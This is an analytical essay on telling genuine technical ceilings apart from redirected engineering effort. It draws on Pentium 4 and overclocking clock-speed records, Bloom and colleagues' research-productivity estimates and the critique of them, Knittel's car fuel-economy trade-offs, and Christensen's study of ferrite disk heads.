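In August 2001, a day after Intel introduced a 2 GHz Pentium 4, its executive vice president Paul Otellini told developers that the chip's basic design would reach 10 GHz over its lifetime. He had a prototype on stage that ran at up to 3.5 GHz. Intel's *Keynote Transcript* (Otellini, 2001) and a report from the same day, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001), both include the forecast.

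In the same speech, Otellini said that gigahertz were necessary but not sufficient. He asked the industry to change where it invested after 20 years of chasing the next megahertz, described a "power wall" in laptops, and listed parallel processing among Intel's priorities. So Intel was already putting effort into other goals while its clock speeds were rising fast, and it seems to have expected to do both.

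In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4. In September its president, Otellini, announced that the company was dedicating all its future product designs to multicore chips (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004). He expected more than 40% of Intel's desktop shipments to be dual-core by the end of 2006.

In October 2004, Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, which it had already delayed once. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, called this the end, for now, of a 25-year run. The reasons are not entirely clear. Intel's spokesman said only that it was the right decision for the company and its customers, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004), while an outside analyst blamed power and heat. CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* adds that Intel had blamed the earlier delay on inventory, the market and its own execution. The Register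 (2004) reported that Intel thought its people's time was better spent on dual-core and other projects than on a chip that was simply faster.

That last account describes redirected effort, but the cubic rule suggests why the other projects looked better. The Register also expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in about 2006, but Intel did not sell a desktop chip with a standard clock of 4 GHz until 2014.

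Intel stopped at 3.8 GHz, but the Pentium 4's transistors could switch faster. Two days after Intel cancelled the 4 GHz model, a Japanese overclocker ran a Pentium 4 at 6,042 MHz. Another chip from the Pentium 4 line passed 8,000 MHz in January 2007. The design could run well above 4 GHz if cooled with liquid nitrogen.

### The record since 1996

The dates and speeds here come mainly from Pieter-Jan Plaisier's *CPU Overclocking World Record History*. Plaisier worked for years at HWBOT, the website where overclockers submit and rank their results, and he pieced together the earlier records from news stories and old databases. The average gains use his figures for every speed except the final one.

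| Period | Record at start (MHz) | Record at end (MHz) | Average gain per year (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1996 – January 2007 | 233 | 8,000 | 741 |
| January 2007 – November 2012 | 8,000 | 8,794 | 136 |
| November 2012 – October 2022 | 8,794 | 8,813 | 2 |
| October 2022 – May 2026 | 8,813 | 9,206 | 110 |

In the second period AMD, Intel's main rival, took the record with its FX chips. A team assembled by AMD reached 8,429 MHz in Austin on 31 August 2011, and AMD (2011) announced the result before the chip went on sale. Nobody ran a benchmark or stress test on the record chip, according to TechNewsWorld's *Don't Try This at Home*. Within just over two months another overclocker had reached 8,709 MHz, and a later FX chip reached 8,794 MHz in 2012.

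Intel's Raptor Lake chips ended the long wait for a new record when they reached 8,813 MHz in October 2022. They reached 9,008 MHz that December, which Intel publicised. The record then rose to 9,044 MHz in October 2023 and 9,118 MHz in March 2024. As of late November 2026, the official processor record was 9,206 MHz, which the Chinese overclocker wytiwx set on 15 May 2026 (HWBOT, 2026).

The status of two records from 2025 is uncertain. HWBOT (2025) listed a result of 9,130 MHz by wytiwx, but Hofer (2026), in *9206 MHz*, could no longer find it on the site and suspected that HWBOT had ruled it invalid. The dispute concerns a difference of 13 MHz, which does not affect the trend.

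The record clock speed rose by 777 MHz in the 14.7 years between AMD's 2011 record and May 2026. That is 53 MHz, or about 0.6%, a year, compared with 40% a year before 2007. Knight, in *CPU overclockers hit a ceiling, and it happened about 17 years ago*, took a chart of these records as evidence of a ceiling, and Tom's Hardware also saw physical limits in it, in *Raptor Lake 9.1 GHz overclockers share secrets*. But the chart plots only speed against time, and doesn't show that the chips available to overclockers changed a great deal.

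### How to run a processor at 9 GHz

Overclockers start by finding an unusually good chip. Chips of the same model vary, so teams test dozens or hundreds of them. Plaisier (2024) estimates in *Raptor Lake's Unbreakable Overclocking World Record* that the chip behind the 9,118 MHz record was about 100 MHz better than the next best among thousands that overclockers had tried. He was on the team that set the record, which had help from Intel and the motherboard maker ASUS.

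The team then cools the chip with liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C, or liquid helium, which boils at −269 °C. The lowest possible value of S in the leakage formula is proportional to absolute temperature, so a very cold transistor leaks much less. The cold also lowers the resistance of the chip's wires. Many chips stop working at these temperatures, a problem overclockers call a cold bug.

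*First 9 GHz CPU Overclock*, on Plaisier's website SkatterBencher, describes the December 2022 session. The team had about 100 litres of helium, enough for about an hour in ideal conditions. The first attempt reached 8,952 MHz before the system had trouble starting in the cold. A second chip failed below −200 °C, and a third worked in the cold but was too slow. The team went back to the first chip with the helium running low. One result fell about 3 MHz short of 9 GHz, another exceeded it, and a slightly higher speed crashed the machine before the software could record it. Between attempts the team held the chip at 800 MHz, and they used a red button to release it just long enough to register a result.

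The team used the remaining helium to run two short calculation benchmarks at 8.44 GHz. That speed is 6% below the official figure, but it is a better measure of what the chip could usefully do.

The same chip had set the October record of 8,813 MHz with liquid nitrogen. Switching to helium and preparing for two more months added 196 MHz, or 2.2%, even though helium cooled the chip most of the remaining way to absolute zero. The next three official records added 35, 74 and 89 MHz. One would expect such small gains from so much effort near the ceiling of a particular design.

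In 2026 the team again used helium, and HWBOT's *New CPU WR, now set at 9206.34 MHz by wytiwx (CN)* reports a temperature of −256 °C. Only one core reached 9.2 GHz. heise online's *Record clock speed* reports that seven of the chip's eight fast cores were active and the smaller efficiency cores were switched off. Wccftech also gives seven, but Omelchenko (2026), in *Intel Core i9-14900KF reaches 9.2Ghz setting a new CPU frequency world record*, says only one core was enabled. The model's factory maximum is 6 GHz, so all this work raised the clock speed by 53% on one core for a few seconds.

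Plaisier suggested in 2024 that his team's record might never be broken, because helium is hard to handle, the chip was one of a kind and few other chips could withstand the cold. The record lasted 26 months before it was beaten by a chip of the same design that wytiwx's team had first tried with helium in 2023. The new record was only 1% higher, which gives some support to Plaisier's view of the design.

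### The design matters more than the date

If overclockers had been pressing against a limit of silicon itself, the best chips of each generation should have stalled at about the same speed. They didn't. Plaisier lists the highest speed that anyone reached with each of 18 designs from 2011 to 2022:

| Design | Year | Highest speed (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 2011 | 6,382 |
| AMD Piledriver (FX) | 2012 | 8,794 |
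| AMD Excavator | 2015 | 4,903 |
| AMD Zen | 2017 | 5,905 |
| Intel Comet Lake | 2020 | 7,707 |
| AMD Zen 4 | 2022 | 7,471 |

Some of the gaps between chips' record clock speeds reflect how hard overclockers tried, since few people would use helium on a cheap Excavator chip. But Zen was AMD's flagship, with smaller transistors than the FX, and its best result was a third lower than the FX's. The overall record stood from 2012 to 2022 largely because neither AMD nor Intel was selling a chip suited to extreme overclocking.

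A simple model shows why designs differ so much. A processor handles each instruction in stages, like an assembly line, and the clock can't tick faster than the slowest stage allows. If the logic for one instruction takes a total time T, and the designers divide it evenly into N stages, each with a fixed overhead t₀ for passing on its result, the highest clock is

f = 1 / (T/N + t₀).

In an invented example, a processor's logic takes T = 2,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in total, and each pipeline stage adds an overhead of t₀ = 20 picoseconds. Ten stages allow 4.5 GHz, and 20 stages allow 8.3 GHz with the same transistors. But programs keep branching, and the processor has to predict which way they will go. After a wrong prediction it throws away the work in progress, and a longer pipeline loses more work. The Pentium 4 had 20 stages, twice as many as the Pentium III, which helped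 Intel market its chips on clock speed. AMD's FX chips also favoured high clock speeds, but they were slower in everyday use than Intel chips with lower ones.

The old Pentium 4 line suggests that overclocking records don't track transistor quality closely. A Celeron D, a cheap relative of the Pentium 4 released in 2006, reached 8,309 MHz in 2011. The 2026 record is only 11% higher, despite many generations of smaller transistors. This is partly because transistors no longer get much faster as they shrink, and partly because designers used the improvements to do more work in each cycle, but the records don't show how much each factor contributed.

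A proper test would need a chipmaker that designs for clock speed and has customers willing to pay for it. IBM comes closest. Its POWER6 server chip of 2007 ran at 4.7 GHz, well above anything in a PC, and its zEC12 mainframe of 2012 ran at 5.5 GHz. Banks and airlines buy mainframes partly for work that is hard to split up, and they accept prices and cooling systems that PC buyers would not. IBM's z17 mainframe of 2025 also runs at 5.5 GHz.

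IBM had good reasons to want faster clocks, so its thirteen years without an increase are stronger evidence of a practical limit than the overclocking chart. But this limit applies to speeds a machine can sustain all day on every core, and IBM was also working on larger memories inside the chip and special circuits for encryption and AI. With POWER7, in 2010, IBM had gone from two cores to eight and accepted a clock of about 4 GHz.

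### Factory clocks began to rise again

PC clock speeds eventually rose above 3.8 GHz. Manufacturers began to give each chip a guaranteed base speed and a higher boost speed, which one or two cores can reach for a while if power and temperature allow. In 2013 AMD sold an FX chip with a 5 GHz boost and an unusually high power rating of 220 watts. Intel's mainstream chips reached 5 GHz in 2018.

The race became serious after AMD became a real competitor again with its Ryzen chips, first sold in 2017. In 2022 AMD's fastest desktop chip had a boost clock of 5.7 GHz. Intel reached 6.0 GHz with a special version of Raptor Lake and then 6.2 GHz in March 2024. The timing is consistent with competition driving the increase, but competition can't explain all of it because manufacturing also improved. According to Plaisier, Intel credited a refined process with up to 600 MHz of the gain over its previous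 design.

Intel's fastest factory clock speed rose from 3.8 to 6.2 GHz, an increase of 63%, or about 2.5% a year. The overclocking record rose by only 14% between January 2007 and March 2024, so its ratio to Intel's fastest factory speed fell from 2.1 to about 1.5. Factory chips came closer to the record only in short bursts, and the 6.2 GHz chip's base speed is 3.2 GHz, lower than the Pentium 4's permanent 3.8 GHz.

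Intel may have pushed clock speeds too far with its fastest Raptor Lake chips, which became notorious for crashes. In 2024, the company traced much of the trouble to chips that requested too high a voltage, which damaged them over time. Its next desktop design had a boost clock of 5.7 GHz, and overclockers got it to 7.489 GHz, according to TechSpot. A newer Intel chip reached 7.650 GHz in June 2026, in an entry that ranked 317th on HWBOT (2026).

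Plaisier expects future chips to do worse in extreme cold because they combine more kinds of circuit in one package. If he is right, the record could stand for decades while processors keep improving. It would then be weak evidence of how fast a chip could run if someone designed it for speed.

### A ceiling for a design, for silicon and for computing

There is good evidence that Raptor Lake has a clock speed ceiling. Several teams with special equipment have tried for years to raise the record, and each new record since the first run with helium has been higher by only about 1% or less. A result of 9.3 GHz would not be surprising, but 12 GHz would be.

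The evidence is much weaker for silicon. In 2006 IBM and the Georgia Institute of Technology reported a silicon-germanium transistor that ran at 500 GHz at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero, and at about 350 GHz at room temperature. These figures describe a single transistor, so they don't show that a 350 GHz processor is possible. Each stage of a processor sends its signals through a chain of perhaps 15 or 20 switches and the wires between them. Even light covers only 3.3 centimetres in one cycle at 9.2 GHz, and signals in a chip's wires are slower. But the gap between transistor and processor speeds is large enough to suggest that heat, wiring and designers' choices limit clock speed well before the transistor does.

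Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance, can run digital logic faster than 9 GHz. Japanese researchers have used them instead of silicon to run small experimental processors at about 20 GHz. These processors are far simpler than a PC chip and need constant cooling with liquid helium, so they can't replace one.

Clock speed also became a poor measure of how much computing a chip can do. The record clock speed for graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations side by side, is only 4,837 MHz, set in November 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record*. That chip has 2,048 arithmetic units and a factory boost of 3.13 GHz. If each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the chip performs about 12,800 billion operations a second. Otellini put a typical PC of 2004 at five to seven billion. A mid-range graphics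 card can do roughly 2,000 times as much arithmetic as that PC on work that splits into thousands of pieces, at a lower clock speed than the Pentium 4's.

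## Counting research effort and estimating trade-offs

Cancelled contracts and company announcements show roughly where aircraft and processor engineers went, but not how many moved or how much this slowed progress on the old metric. Economists have two statistical methods for estimating such quantities. One divides the progress in a metric by the research that went into it. The other compares many products on sale to estimate how good one quality could have been if the others had stayed the same.

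### Progress per researcher

The best-known study of the first kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It defines research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the metric ÷ effective number of researchers.

If it takes 100 researchers to keep a metric growing at 10% a year, and later takes 200, research productivity has halved.

Few firms publish how many researchers work on a given metric, but many publish their research spending. Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Without this step, a team of constant size would seem to grow as wages rose. The calculation also gives lower-paid researchers less weight, so someone earning half the average income counts as half a person.

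Effort figures like these would be enough to distinguish the hypothetical technologies A and B, whose performance followed the same path despite very different amounts of effort.

### Moore's law and the growth of chip research

The study's main case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising in about 2004, but transistor counts kept growing at roughly 35% a year.

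Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Growth in transistor counts did not speed up, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same headline figure.

Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by exactly 35% every year, so the fall they calculate in research productivity is just the inverse of the rise in research effort. They correctly point out that accounting for a recent slowdown would make the fall steeper. But because they hold the growth rate constant, their series can't show when progress slowed.

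A steady trend can depend heavily on rising effort. Bloom and colleagues discuss a model in which each advance makes the next one harder:

growth rate = α · A^(−β) · S,

where A is the metric, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly returns diminish. For chips they estimate it at 0.2, which means that each doubling of the transistor count cuts the growth a given team can achieve by about 13%.

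If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, growth in transistor counts would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, according to this model. Chips would then have had roughly 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about 3 million times as many. Progress would have appeared to fade much as it does near a ceiling, even though chips could have held about 3,000 times more transistors.

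A rapid fall in research productivity also does not mean that a ceiling is close. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, so returns diminish far more sharply there than in chips. Yet research productivity fell more slowly in the whole economy, by 5.3% a year. It fell faster in chips because firms kept adding researchers so quickly, since better chips were worth the money.

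Bloom and colleagues suggest that the speed of airplanes may have improved slowly because its β is large, but they don't estimate β. The history of the Mach 3 aircraft suggests that a fall in research effort, S, could also explain the slow improvement. In the same equation, growth falls when S falls, and the US government had cancelled most of the work on faster crewed jets by 1968. Estimating β for aircraft speed would require a count of the engineers who were still working on it afterwards.

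### Crops and medicine

The crop studies measure the average harvest per acre on American farms. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table shows how effort and research productivity changed between 1969 and 2009, first counting only research on better seeds and then adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Productivity, seeds only | Effort with crop protection | Productivity with crop protection |
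|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23.0 | ÷ 52.2 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12.0 |
| Soybeans | × 23.4 | ÷ 18.7 | × 7.3 | ÷ 5.8 |
| Cotton | × 10.6 | ÷ 3.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | ÷ 11.7 | × 2.0 | ÷ 3.8 |

For cotton, research productivity fell by nearly three-quarters if we count only seed research, but rose by about two-thirds if we also count crop protection research. Both kinds of research plausibly raise yields, so it's hard to say which figure is right. For the other three crops, productivity fell under both measures, but the size of the fall differs by a factor of three or four.

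Spending on medical research is difficult to find for individual diseases, so Bloom and colleagues counted scientific publications instead, and measured progress by the years of life saved as death rates fell. For cancer between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 if all publications are counted, and by a factor of 4.8 if only clinical trials are. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, the figures are 5.3 and 25.3. Publications are a weak measure of effort, because scientists may have started to publish more papers from the same amount of work.

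Cancer research also became more productive at first, as one would expect in the early part of an S-curve, but its productivity fell after the mid-1980s. Each clinical-trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006.

Falling research productivity can also recover. American regulators approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate from 1970, while research effort rose about ninefold. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but after a run of good years the overall decline was only a factor of 5 by 2014. A forecaster who concluded in 2007 that drug research was approaching a ceiling would have been wrong, at least over the next seven years.

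Bloom and colleagues also studied thousands of listed American companies to see whether these cases were typical, using growth in sales and similar figures instead of a technical metric. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of their sample. But sales depend on much besides technology, and the main results exclude decades in which a firm's sales shrank. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States.

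### Which research went into the metric?

The method needs the effort that went into one particular metric, and company accounts usually give only a total. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways to separate out the research behind Moore's law:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | × 18 |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | × 8 |
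| As above, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | × 11 |
| Intel alone, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | × 347 |

The scaling matters because the semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The last row has the opposite problem of counting too little research. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its enormous increase mostly reflects the growth of one young company.

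Redirected effort looks just like a ceiling if the accounts don't show a change in what engineers work on. Suppose a firm spends its whole research budget on speed, which rises by 10% a year. The firm then moves four-fifths of its engineers to energy use, and speed rises by only 2% a year. Dividing that 2% by the whole budget makes research productivity appear to have fallen to a fifth of its old level, although the engineers still working on speed are as productive as before.

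Something like this may have happened in the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues mention that designers had recently shifted their focus from speed towards saving energy, and that established firms in general may have turned to "defensive" research that protects their market position. Both shifts would lower measured research productivity without making transistors harder to shrink.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, take this line of criticism much further. Their self-published essay starts from the eighteenfold rise in chip research and removes it in four steps:

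- Scaling by semiconductor patents brings the factor down from 18 to 8, as in Bloom and colleagues' own table.
- If semiconductors found twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors, only half of that research concerned denser chips, and the factor is 4.
- If the most gifted engineers left for software and those who remained had a quarter as many ideas each, the factor is 1.
- If ageing companies made it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, the factor is 0.5.

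The first step is based on data and the other three on suppositions. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant. The last step also concedes part of the argument, because progress that needs twice as many people in a slow-moving company really has become more expensive, even if the physics is no harder. Still, the steps show that the size of the decline depends on things nobody has measured.

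### Do wages measure talent?

The talent step matters most here, because a field can lose its best people while its budget stays the same. Bloom and colleagues answer that wages reflect this loss. If a firm replaces a brilliant engineer with an average one, it will pay less, so measured effort falls too.

Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies much less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. The average for men with a four-year degree was $20,516, so by the wage measure he counted as about 1.2 researchers. His case illustrates how a firm could lose an exceptional engineer with hardly any change in its accounts, though one example can't show how pay and talent relate across an industry.

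Bloom and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the wage series. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so graduate pay may have risen more slowly than pay for researchers of constant ability. If the gap was one percentage point a year, chip research grew about 12-fold rather than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided research spending by national income per person instead of graduate pay.

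Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they find. If output depends on S^0.75 rather than S, where S is the number of researchers, an eighteenfold increase in researchers raises useful effort only about ninefold. All these corrections reduce the estimated decline in research productivity, but they don't come close to removing it.

In a reply printed with the critique, the four economists ask whether anyone believes that the world had the same number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. Their doubt is fair, and their critics share it, but it does little to establish the size of the decline.

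### Which output should count?

The critics' other main objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Transistor counts grew by a steady percentage, but the number added each year was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is something that adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000 instead of falling by a factor of 18.

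Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because exponential growth is what raises living standards, and they note that the paper's title might be more accurate as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is a good reason for economists to use percentages, but an engineer can't tell from it how hard the next improvement will be.

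Whether gains are measured as percentages or absolute amounts matters less outside chips. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields grew by about the same number of bushels each year. If so, corn research also became less productive when measured in bushels, by a factor of roughly 5 or 23 depending on which research is counted. The choice matters even less once a metric has nearly stopped changing, because one percent of it is then a nearly constant amount. Someone studying a plateau can therefore compare gains per unit of effort in either form.

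A badly chosen measure of output can show a plateau that the technology hasn't reached. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. In those years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions and badly allocated capital can lower total factor productivity while technology improves, so a stall in it is poor evidence that technology has stalled.

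### Fuel economy and heavier, more powerful cars

The second method uses data on the products themselves, so it doesn't need figures for research spending. American cars are a good subject because engineers can use the same improvement to save fuel or to move a heavier, faster car. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, reports that the fuel economy of new vehicles rose by only 15% between 1980 and 2006. But the average new car's horsepower rose by 80% and its weight by 12% between 1980 and 2004.

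Knittel collected data on nearly every model of car and light truck on sale in the United States in those years, leaving out the heaviest trucks. He then fitted equations of the form

ln(mpg) = year effect + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + controls,

where mpg is miles per gallon and torque is the engine's turning force. The controls include diesel engines, manual gearboxes and the manufacturer. Because the equation uses logarithms, each β gives the approximate percentage change in fuel economy when weight, horsepower or torque changes by 1%.

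The β terms describe movement along the technology frontier, where a maker trades fuel economy for power or size. The year effects measure how far the frontier has moved since 1980, or how much farther a car of the same weight and power could go on a gallon. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency in AI similarly separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more computing power.

For passenger cars, 10% less weight went with a little over 4% more fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.7% more. Take a car that does 25 miles per gallon. If its makers cut both weight and horsepower by 10% and leave torque alone, the estimates imply

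25 × 1.042 × 1.027 ≈ 26.8 miles per gallon.

This is a gain of about 7% with no new technology.

Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. His lowest main estimate for cars is a year effect of 0.485, which he converts to 58%. An exact conversion gives 62%, so his figure of nearly 60% is, if anything, slightly low.

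His published averages also allow a rough estimate of how the progress in cars was used. The table multiplies his estimates by the change in the average car model on sale, unweighted by sales.

| Change from 1980 to 2006 | Effect on ln(mpg) |
|---|---|
| Better technology (year effect) | +0.51 |
| Horsepower, from 111 to 247 | −0.21 |
| Weight, from 3,042 to 3,455 pounds | −0.05 |
| Torque, from 226 to 330 foot-pounds | −0.02 |
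| Fewer diesels, and manual gearboxes losing their advantage | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.18 |
| Actual change, from 22.9 to 27.1 mpg | +0.17 |

The total comes close to the actual change. About two-fifths of the technical progress went into horsepower, far more than into extra weight.

This is strong evidence against a performance ceiling for fuel economy. Carmakers replaced carburettors with fuel injection, fitted more valves to each cylinder and improved their automatic gearboxes, all of which could save fuel. They used much of the saving to increase power because buyers wanted it. Petrol also became about 30% cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004, and the federal fuel economy standard for cars did not rise after 1990.

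### Could engineers have built those cars?

Knittel's 60% is an estimate for a fleet that nobody built in full. He estimates the trade-offs from differences between models on sale and assumes that engineers could have made the same trades within one model. But a light car with a small engine may also have narrower tyres or a different shape, and these may account for some of its fuel economy. Knittel acknowledges that his estimates could be mere correlations. If so, they show what happens when buyers choose different existing models rather than what happens when engineers redesign a car.

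The estimate also spans a large difference in horsepower. The average car of 1980 had less than half the horsepower of the average car of 2006, so the 2006 models most like it were probably among the least powerful on sale. Small errors in the horsepower trade-off grow when it is applied to such a large difference.

Knittel checked this in two ways. He estimated the trade-offs using only cars from 1980 to 1982 and applied them to later models, which gave a gain of 53% to 86% by 2006, depending on the form of the equation. He also matched each 2006 car with the four most similar cars from 1980, which gave 61%. Matching gave much less stable results for trucks, and their estimated progress since 1980 dropped sharply between 2005 and 2006. That drop is probably noise, since truck technology surely did not regress that much in a year.

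Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling found less progress in an earlier engineering study. According to Knittel, they calculated that fuel economy could have risen by 12% between 1987 and 2004 if weight, size and acceleration had stayed constant. His own estimates imply about 22% for the same period. He suspects their figure is too low because they measured engine efficiency and air resistance indirectly. He may be right, but their figure is little more than half of his, so the "nearly 60%" estimate should have a wide margin of error.

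The estimate could also overstate progress if makers spent more on fuel-saving parts in each car, because some of the apparent progress would then be more expensive equipment. Knittel had no figures for that spending, so he used prices as a stand-in. Controlling for each car's price relative to others in the same year lowered the 2006 year effect from 0.511 to 0.483. Controlling for its inflation-adjusted price instead lowered it to 0.500, and a comparison of ordinary and luxury brands from the same companies gave 0.460.

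These changes are small, but price is a crude measure of spending on engines because it also includes leather seats and profit. Competition may also have forced makers to absorb the cost of better engines without raising prices. If they did spend more, fuel economy still had no ceiling, but makers were less free to choose the extra miles per gallon than the equation suggests.

The method also measures the typical model rather than the best that anyone could build, so the year effects mix new inventions with the spread of old ones. For example, the one-time switch to front-wheel drive became common in the early 1980s and was nearly universal in cars by 1990.

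### Did standards change the rate of progress?

The frontier for cars moved fastest in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and the federal standard was rising. The standard required each maker's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and 27.5 in 1985. Progress averaged 3.5% a year while the standard was rising, compared with about 1.9% over the whole study period.

Knittel tested the connection with a simple regression on 26 yearly changes. A 10% rise in the car standard was associated with progress in cars about 1.1 percentage points faster that year, and a doubling of the petrol price with progress about 2 points faster. For trucks, higher petrol prices were again associated with faster progress. A rise in the truck standard was associated with slightly slower progress, but that estimate was too uncertain to mean much.

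Knittel warns against reading too much into these results, because the spread of front-wheel drive and fuel injection would have produced good results in the early 1980s even without a new standard. He cites firmer evidence from a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, which found that efficiency standards sped up progress in room air conditioners but found no effect of gas prices on the efficiency of gas water heaters.

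Standards can also force carmakers to use improvements for fuel economy instead of power. Knittel's forecasts of the possible effect assume that technology would improve from 2006 to 2016 at its average past rate, and that buyers would keep the same mix of cars and trucks. The fleet averaged 25.8 miles per gallon in 2006.

| Weight and power after 2006 | Fuel economy in 2016 (mpg) |
|---|---|
| Keep growing at the old rate | 24.3 |
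| Stay at 2006 levels | 30.9 |
| Go halfway back to 1980 levels | 35.3 |
| Return to 1980 levels | 39.7 |

The same ten years of progress could leave fuel economy 6% lower or 54% higher. Knittel doesn't predict which, because that depends on what buyers want and what carmakers can charge. The table shows that a fleet's fuel economy could fall slightly even as its technology improved every year. The Obama administration's standard of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016 was achievable if carmakers reversed about half of the increase in weight and power.

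### When effort is secret or a measure is missing

Dividing progress by effort requires data on research spending on the particular metric over many years, from every firm that contributed, and a wage series to adjust it. Frontier estimation requires data on each product's main qualities, and enough products with different mixes of them to reveal the trade-offs. Frontier estimation works well for cars, which have hundreds of models a year, but not for Mach 3 aircraft, because there were only a few types and they differed in almost everything.

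Secrecy can bias the first method in either direction. If a firm quietly moves people off a metric while its total budget stays public, the metric will seem to have become harder to improve. If outsiders miss a secret programme still working on the metric, the remaining researchers will seem more productive than they are. Changes in secrecy over time are especially harmful. Bloom and colleagues warn that if the records miss more research in the early years than in the later ones, research productivity will appear to decline when it hasn't.

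Frontier estimation works even if firms hide their research budgets, as long as their products are on sale. It can detect a shift from fuel economy to power because the equation includes both. But if carmakers cut their research budgets and paid larger dividends, the frontier would advance more slowly, just as it would near a technical limit, and the year effects could not distinguish the two causes.

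An unmeasured quality causes a similar error. Someone could compare fighter aircraft by speed, weight and range but have no data on how visible they are to radar. When designers turned to stealth, their progress would not show up in the comparison, and the frontier would appear to have stopped moving.

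## What happened when engineers returned to a stalled metric

Engineers sometimes return to a metric they had stopped working on. If they soon improve it with much the same technology, the old level was not a performance ceiling. A ceiling becomes more likely if they fail despite being well funded.

### Disk drives and a forecast that came true

The clearest case comes from Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of the disk drive industry. A hard disk stores each bit as a magnetised patch on a spinning platter, and a head floating just above the surface writes and reads the patches. The main metric is recording density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch, which equals tracks per inch multiplied by bits per inch along each track.

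In the 1970s manufacturers made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. They ground a small block into shape and wound wire around it. Smaller bits required finer heads, and engineers doubted they could grind ferrite much more precisely. The likely replacement was the thin-film head, made from thin layers of metal using chipmaking methods.

The computer makers Control Data and Fujitsu expected ferrite heads to reach their limit soon, so they cut their work on them and turned to thin-film heads. The density of their drives then stopped rising, as the forecast implied. But thin-film heads took longer to develop than planned, so the firms went back to ferrite and roughly tripled the density it achieved.

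Density rose past its old level, which could not have happened if that level had been a ceiling. The same companies were working with the same basic kind of head, and they returned to improving density before decades of outside progress could confound the comparison.

IBM and Fujitsu reached very different limits with ferrite heads. IBM, which introduced thin-film heads in 1979, switched from ferrite at 3.5 million bits per square inch, while Fujitsu eventually reached 30 million, more than eight times as much. Makers of ferrite drives achieved such gains by grinding heads to finer dimensions and coating disks with smaller, more evenly spread magnetic particles. They also added a thin layer of metal at the gap in the head, which strengthened its magnetic field, and used codes that packed more data onto each track.

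Some of these improvements were to the disk or the electronics, so the figure of 30 million is for the whole drive, not just the head. It shows that ferrite heads could work at that density, but not how much of the gain came from them.

Christensen used both the specifications of drives on sale and interviews with people in the industry. The product data show when density rose, and the interviews explain why it had stopped. That explanation deserves some caution, because an engineer looking back may prefer to remember a failure as a decision to work on something else. But if the engineers had run out of ideas for ferrite, it's hard to see how they tripled its density soon afterwards.

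Christensen's measure of effort is weaker. He used revenue as a stand-in for the effort on Foster's horizontal axis, but revenue, like a total research budget, can't show engineers moving from ferrite to thin film within a firm, as happened at Control Data and Fujitsu.

Christensen concluded that forecasting a limit can cause the plateau it predicts. Managers who expect little more from a technology take engineers off it, and the resulting plateau seems to confirm the forecast. Control Data and Fujitsu learned that ferrite could still improve only because its replacement, thin film, was late. If thin film had arrived on time, people would probably still cite ferrite as a technology that reached its limit in the 1970s.

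This doesn't make IBM's early switch a blunder. Thin-film heads eventually replaced ferrite, as forecasters had predicted, and Christensen found that neither the firms that switched early nor those that kept improving the old components gained a strategic advantage over the other. But the forecasters badly underestimated how much ferrite heads could improve.

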